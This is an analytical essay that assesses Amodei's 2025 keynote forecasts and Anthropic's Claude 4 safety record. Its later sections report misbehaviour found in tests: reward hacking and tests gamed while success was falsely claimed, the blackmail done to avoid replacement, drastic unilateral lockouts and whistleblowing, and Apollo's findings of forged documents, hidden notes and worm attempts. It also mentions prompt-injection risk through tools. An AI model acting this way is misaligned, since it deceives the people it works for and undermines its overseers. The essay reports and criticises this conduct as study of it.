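The best-known candidate is Medvi, an American telehealth company that sells weight-loss drugs. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* recounts that The New York Times called it a $1.8 billion company with just two employees. That figure could refer to annual sales or to what investors would pay for the business. Medvi sells compounded drugs that it doesn't make, so a good part of any revenue presumably goes to suppliers. If the figure refers to sales and margins are thin, the company could be worth much less.

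Forrester also collects more serious criticisms. Reporters found that Medvi's marketing used fake doctor profiles and AI-generated before-and-after pictures of nonexistent patients. The US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter about deceptive labelling that presented it as the drugs' compounder, and about unauthorised claims that its products were equivalent to brand-name drugs. The agency said that failure to fix the violations could lead to seizure or an injunction. If the allegations are accurate, part of Medvi's growth came from using AI to deceive customers, which Amodei was not encouraging developers to do.

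InfoQ reports that Amodei repeated the forecast in May 2026 and noted that two-person companies built with AI were already valued at more than a billion dollars. No one-person company had publicly reached that mark by early December. With less than four weeks left, the forecast looks likely to fail if taken literally. It still came much closer than most people would have expected in 2025, and the difference between one employee and two is weak evidence about AI, since neither number includes the contractors and suppliers who do the rest of the work.

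### Many diseases vanquished in five years

Looking five years ahead, Amodei returned to biology and said he hoped that many of today's diseases would be "vanquished" by then, or by May 2030. He gave no probability and did not list the diseases, so this forecast will be hard to score. He also predicted that AI would not revolutionise biomedicine within a year because the field moves slowly, and he seems to have been right.

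Software can remove some of the delay. Gerstenhaber said the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to draft clinical study reports in under 10 minutes instead of 15 weeks. But clinical trials usually take years, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. A new treatment would probably have to be in human trials already, or very close to them, to defeat a disease by 2030.

### Building what is almost possible

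Amodei advised developers to "be ambitious". He recommended attempting products that current models could almost support, but not ones three years out of reach. A team could build everything except the missing capability, and the product would start working when a better model arrived. He compared this to speculative execution, in which a computer processor starts on work before knowing whether it will be needed.

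Krieger gave the example of a founder who had spent two years on a coding agent, trying every new model without success until Sonnet 3.7 made it work. The prototype of Anthropic's own research feature similarly lost track of its task and used tools badly until the newer models came out.

These stories are all about projects that survived, so they leave out founders who ran out of money while waiting for better models. Amodei also argued that early struggles could leave a company with a sturdier product than it needed. Events in 2026 suggest this extra engineering can become a burden. At that year's conference, leaders from Cognition, Gamma and Harvey, three companies that build on AI models, each said they had to rewrite their product after a jump in model ability. Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said smarter models had let the company simplify the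 software around them. The advice to aim slightly beyond current models still seems sound, but founders will probably have to throw away much of what they build in the meantime.

### Software for 20 cents

Amodei said people assume that software is worth making only if thousands or millions will use it. He asked what would happen if making a program for a single event cost 20 cents and took a few seconds. He said nobody knew what that would mean for developers, businesses, startups or users.

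Twenty cents was already a realistic price for something small. At Sonnet 4's rate of $15 per million output tokens, it bought about 13,000 tokens, enough for perhaps a thousand lines of code if the model got it right the first time. Long-running agents use far more tokens, and companies were buying far more code even as each piece became cheaper. According to InfoQ, companies including Uber and ServiceNow were reporting by May 2026 that they had used up their full token budgets in the first months of the year.

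Narayanan recalls widespread predictions that cheap code would lead companies to write their own replacements for the software they subscribed to. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but he says the predicted switch didn't happen, software ships only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. A company that replaces its payroll system has to keep the new one secure, update it when tax rules change and answer for its mistakes, and none of this gets much cheaper when the first version costs 20 cents. Amodei's example was a program for a single event, which needs no maintenance once the event is over.

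### Hallucination and "hard blocks"

BusinessGhana reports that Amodei also told a press session that day that he suspected AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", but in more surprising ways. Hallucinating means making something up and presenting it as true. He also said that people keep looking for "hard blocks" on what AI can do, and that "there's no such thing".

The hallucination claim was awkwardly timed, as a lawyer for Anthropic had apologised in court that month for a filing in which Claude had got names and titles wrong in its citations. Most tests of hallucination compare models with each other, so they can't settle whether the claim is true. A fair test would give people and models the same questions, with the same access to reference works and the same freedom to say "I don't know". Graders who didn't know whether a person or a model had given each answer would then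 count the confident false statements. The choice of people matters too, because a model could easily make fewer false statements about case law than a passer-by but more than a lawyer. Testing the other half of the claim would require also counting the errors that readers fail to notice.

SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions about everyday situations, at least has a human baseline. Nine people averaged 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for Claude Fable, and the test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model. But nine people is a very small sample, and choosing the wrong answer to a multiple-choice puzzle is different from inventing a court case.

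Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models err in "more surprising ways". It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it can't show whether models make fewer errors than people overall.

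The same results mostly support Amodei's view on hard blocks. The best five models scored 100% when allowed four attempts, so they could do these simple tasks even though they sometimes failed. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, had said that week that models had too many "holes". He was also right, because a model that can do a task may not do it every time. Vision was the closest thing to a hard block in the exam. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

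## What he said about safety, and what Anthropic published that day

Amodei said little about safety on stage. When he released the models, he mentioned that Sonnet 4 addressed complaints about overeagerness and reward hacking. During his closing conversation with Krieger, one of them joked that a polygraph test for Claude would make interpretability unnecessary. Krieger then asked about the race to the top and about interpretability. Amodei's only other remark on safety was about people checking agents' work.

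### The race to the top

Krieger said people often see safety and capability as being at odds, and that Amodei's thesis was the opposite. In Sozai's transcript, Amodei defends the thesis by saying that many customers want predictable models they can trust, and that work on predictability also serves Anthropic's long-term aim of keeping models in line with human intent. He also says Anthropic tries to give the wider community useful tools when it considers that responsible. His example is MCP, which became the industry norm three or four months after a quiet release, whereas standards like USB had taken years.

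Good evidence supports the first step, because Anthropic had just fixed a safety-related problem that its customers complained about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company watched more closely for shortcuts during training, changed training tasks that were easy to game, and built new tests to catch the problem early. Customers and safety researchers both wanted the problem fixed, because a model that fakes a passing test is a nuisance to a programmer and would be dangerous in a system that people depend on.

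The improvement was real but uneven. Alongside the 65% reduction on agentic tasks in Anthropic's launch post, the system card has average reductions of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4 in hard-coding, which means writing a program that outputs the answer a test expects without working it out. These are the rates of reward hacking in each test:

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
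| Coding tasks prone to shortcuts, judged by an automatic monitor | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| The same tasks, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, no warning | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with a warning | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

For the impossible tasks, Anthropic wrote realistic requests for Claude Code and then sabotaged them, for example with a faulty test. Without a warning, both new models still took a shortcut about half the time, only 35% less often than Sonnet 3.7. The larger improvement was in following instructions. The warning told the model to write a general solution and to speak up if a test was wrong. It made no real difference to Sonnet 3.7, but it helped the new models a great deal. (On the day of the keynote the card gave Opus 4's rate with a warning as 5%.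 Anthropic published the corrected figure of 19% in August.)

In one of these tasks, the last of four tests expected the wrong value for an integral. Sonnet 3.7 wrote a correct solution, then added code that returned the expected answers to all four tests, and told the user it had succeeded. Opus 4, given the warning, kept its solution unchanged and reported that the test was wrong.

None of this measured overeagerness, which may have been worse in Opus 4 than in earlier models. Anthropic found the new model more willing to act on its own initiative. In test scenarios where users were involved in serious wrongdoing and the instructions included something like "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of their systems or emailing the media and law enforcement.

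Amodei's second step, from predictable models to models that stay in line with human intent, is weaker. Customers press for fixes to problems they run into, but safety researchers worry most about rare failures in unusual situations. A model can also be predictable because it is too obedient. Early versions of Opus 4 would readily help plan a terrorist attack if instructed to. Anthropic largely fixed this before release, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out.

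MCP is also a poor example of a race to the top, because it is a technical standard rather than a safety standard. Other companies adopted it because it made their products more useful. Delaying a model for further testing costs money and lets rivals get ahead, so the quick adoption of MCP is little evidence of whether other companies would copy such a delay. MCP may also add risk, since an agent reads whatever text a connected tool returns, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text.

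Amodei had given a better account a month earlier in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which describes two ways to put pressure on rivals. Anthropic would use interpretability to win customers who need explanations for an AI's decisions, and competitors who didn't like that should invest in it too. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, so that everyone could see which companies were behaving more responsibly.

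Safety reports would have been a good example too. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released the Claude 4 models with a full report, while Google and OpenAI had been criticized for late or missing ones. Anthropic's earlier reports evidently hadn't been enough to make its rivals do the same. Google published a safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in 2026, but legal requirements could explain that as easily as competition with Anthropic.

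### Patterns shared by models and brains

Amodei answered the interpretability question as a former neuroscientist. Ten years earlier, he said, many people expected neuroscience to show them how to build AI. Instead, researchers built it almost from scratch, and AI has influenced neuroscience more than neuroscience has influenced AI. His main example was a type of detector that Chris Olah's team found in artificial vision models and a neuroscientist "replicated" in animal brains a couple of years later.

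*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen artificial neurons in the image-recognition model InceptionV1. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry areas on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background. Each detector combines two groups of simpler neurons, one sensitive to fine patterns and one to coarse patterns, and later layers use the result to help find the edges of objects. The researchers found similar detectors in three other models, all about a third of the way through the network.

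Amodei didn't name the neuroscience paper, but a likely candidate is *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran et al., 2026). It came out in a journal nine months after the keynote, so he would have been thinking of an earlier draft. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate very different images that should all excite the same neuron, then showed them to the mice.

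Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. One side responded to a texture even when it shifted, while the other responded only to a fixed pattern. In 77% of neurons, the texture side preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues note that this "closely parallels" the artificial detectors.

"Replicated" is too strong a word, because the team was searching for any pattern that mouse neurons tolerate and noticed the resemblance afterwards. In one way that makes the result more convincing, since they weren't looking for a match. An artificial network designed the images, which might have biased the results towards features that such networks have. But the images also worked in living mice, where they produced 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

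Amodei's other example was that vision models develop one path for colour and another for brightness or the boundaries between objects. Something like this happened in AlexNet, an early image-recognition model whose designers had split its first layers in two so that it could run on two chips. According to *Branch Specialization*, one half came to detect black-and-white patterns and the other colour, though nobody had designed them to.

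Here, however, biology came first. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* traces the idea of separate channels for colour and form to Livingstone and Hubel's work in the 1980s. Strict separation is controversial, because many neurons respond to both colour and form. *Interocular suppression in chromoluminance patterns measured with SSVEP*, from April 2025, also found no support for it. Amodei's broader suggestion, that different learning systems discover the same natural distinctions, is still plausible, but two examples from vision are weak evidence for his claim that this happens with "any kind of abstract learning system".

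### Interpretability as a safety need

Amodei's essay treats interpretability as an urgent safety problem, though a developer who heard only this answer could have taken it for an interesting branch of science. People don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so nobody can say exactly why it does what it does. Testing may not reveal deception, because a deceptive model could behave well during the test. Amodei compared such testing to trying to identify terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

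Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, which lets the model represent more concepts than it has neurons. In the method Amodei described, researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. They then trace how features activate one another. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates "Dallas", then "Texas", then "Austin". Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

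He wanted the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself expected a reliable scan for very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates the scan would come years too late, so he called for more research and for export controls to gain time.

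Anthropic does not seem close to the 2027 goal. Its assessment of Opus 4 did not use most of its interpretability tools. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* acknowledged that the company's auditing could not yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. Anthropic could still meet the goal, because detecting most problems is easier than ruling out the worst one, but it has at most about a year left.

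### The stricter protections for Opus 4

Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for models that reach certain capability thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

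Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could do this, but hadn't concluded that it could. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside experts reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it was certain to need them, and reserved the right to remove them. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level, ASL-2.

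The main protection against misuse is a set of separate AI models that scan what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of dangerous information. At first they covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because someone building a weapon would need many answers over a long period.

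Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. One is a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. Because the weight files are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be more likely to get caught.

These protections are meant to keep people from misusing the model. They do little to prevent the model from misbehaving on its own, which was the subject of the card's most famous test.

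### The blackmail test and Apollo's advice

In that test, Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that an engineer would soon replace Opus 4 with another AI system, and that the engineer was having an affair. It also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied the new system had different values.

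The 84% comes from a scenario Anthropic designed to make the model choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, so it isn't an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real user. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic saw no sign of the behaviour in ordinary use. The result was still worrying, because Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than earlier models did, and a developer can't guarantee that an agent with access to email will never face a similar situation.

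Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Opus 4 and found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo doubted these efforts would have worked, but advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic.

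Anthropic answered that the early version still had the severe problem of obeying harmful instructions, and that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It believed the final model was roughly in line with others already in use, but it based this on its own tests and had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* raises the concern that blaming obedience could hide other causes, though it also considers the release of Claude 4 quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It would have been better to repeat Apollo's tests before the release.

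### What journalists heard

Journalists at the conference asked about these findings. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's safety work after leaving OpenAI, told Axios that "we ended up in a really good spot" with the final model. He also said the results showed how necessary safety work was, because more capable models gain the abilities they would need to deceive people.

Amodei told journalists that once models could threaten humanity, developers would have to not only test them but also understand them well enough to be certain they would never cause harm. "They're not at that threshold yet," he said. He made the same argument in his essay, and it would have directly answered Krieger's question about interpretability.

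One defence of the keynote is that it was for programmers and not a safety briefing. Anthropic published the system card the same day, and its executives answered questions about it. The card was also unusually thorough. Willison (2025) noted in *System Card* that it was 120 pages long, nearly three times as long as Sonnet 3.7's.

A less generous explanation is that Anthropic kept bad news away from a sales event. Willison linked directly to the PDF because the card didn't seem to have its own web page. More importantly, the card included practical advice for the people in the hall, recommending caution with instructions that invite a model to take bold action in ethically doubtful situations. Developers were about to give Opus 4 access to their files and tools, and Wu had just shown them an agent editing code without asking permission each time. Anthropic didn't hide anything, but a one-minute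 warning would have been useful, and Anthropic most likely left it out because it would have spoiled the launch.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic published an explanation of the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the model might have picked it up in pre-training and post-training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now believes the second cause is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's alignment training (training in how to behave) had used ordinary chat conversations without tools, even though Anthropic was selling Opus 4 as an agent. This mismatch is further evidence against Amodei's claim that commercial and safety work naturally go together.

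*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the longer technical account. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Since those conversations look nothing like the test, the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it.

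Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on these tests, where Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. That figure comes from a later version of the test than the 84% in the system card. But Anthropic found that a good score can mislead. After training on similar scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than later models.

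The Next Web (2026) was sceptical of the idea that the model had only been playing the part of an evil AI, since the harm is the same either way. Later work on Anthropic's alignment blog describes new failures by AI agents in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a change to code. Anthropic seems to have fixed the blackmail, but not the wider problem of agents acting against the people they work for.

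### Pausing, and the criticism of 2026

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei's essay suggests how he might defend the change. He wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead.

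That is a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with a race to the top, in which one company has to adopt a safety practice first and accept the disadvantage until others follow. If Anthropic will pause only when its rivals do, it is waiting for them to lead on the safety measure that would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

The decision was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised in November 2026. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. More than a thousand people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They probably had very different reasons for signing, and the number of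 signatures is weak evidence of how safe Claude is.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, is more informative. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intent was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and was not confident that the company's methods would show if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

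Amodei had given journalists much the same reassurance in May 2025, and it becomes weaker with each more capable model.
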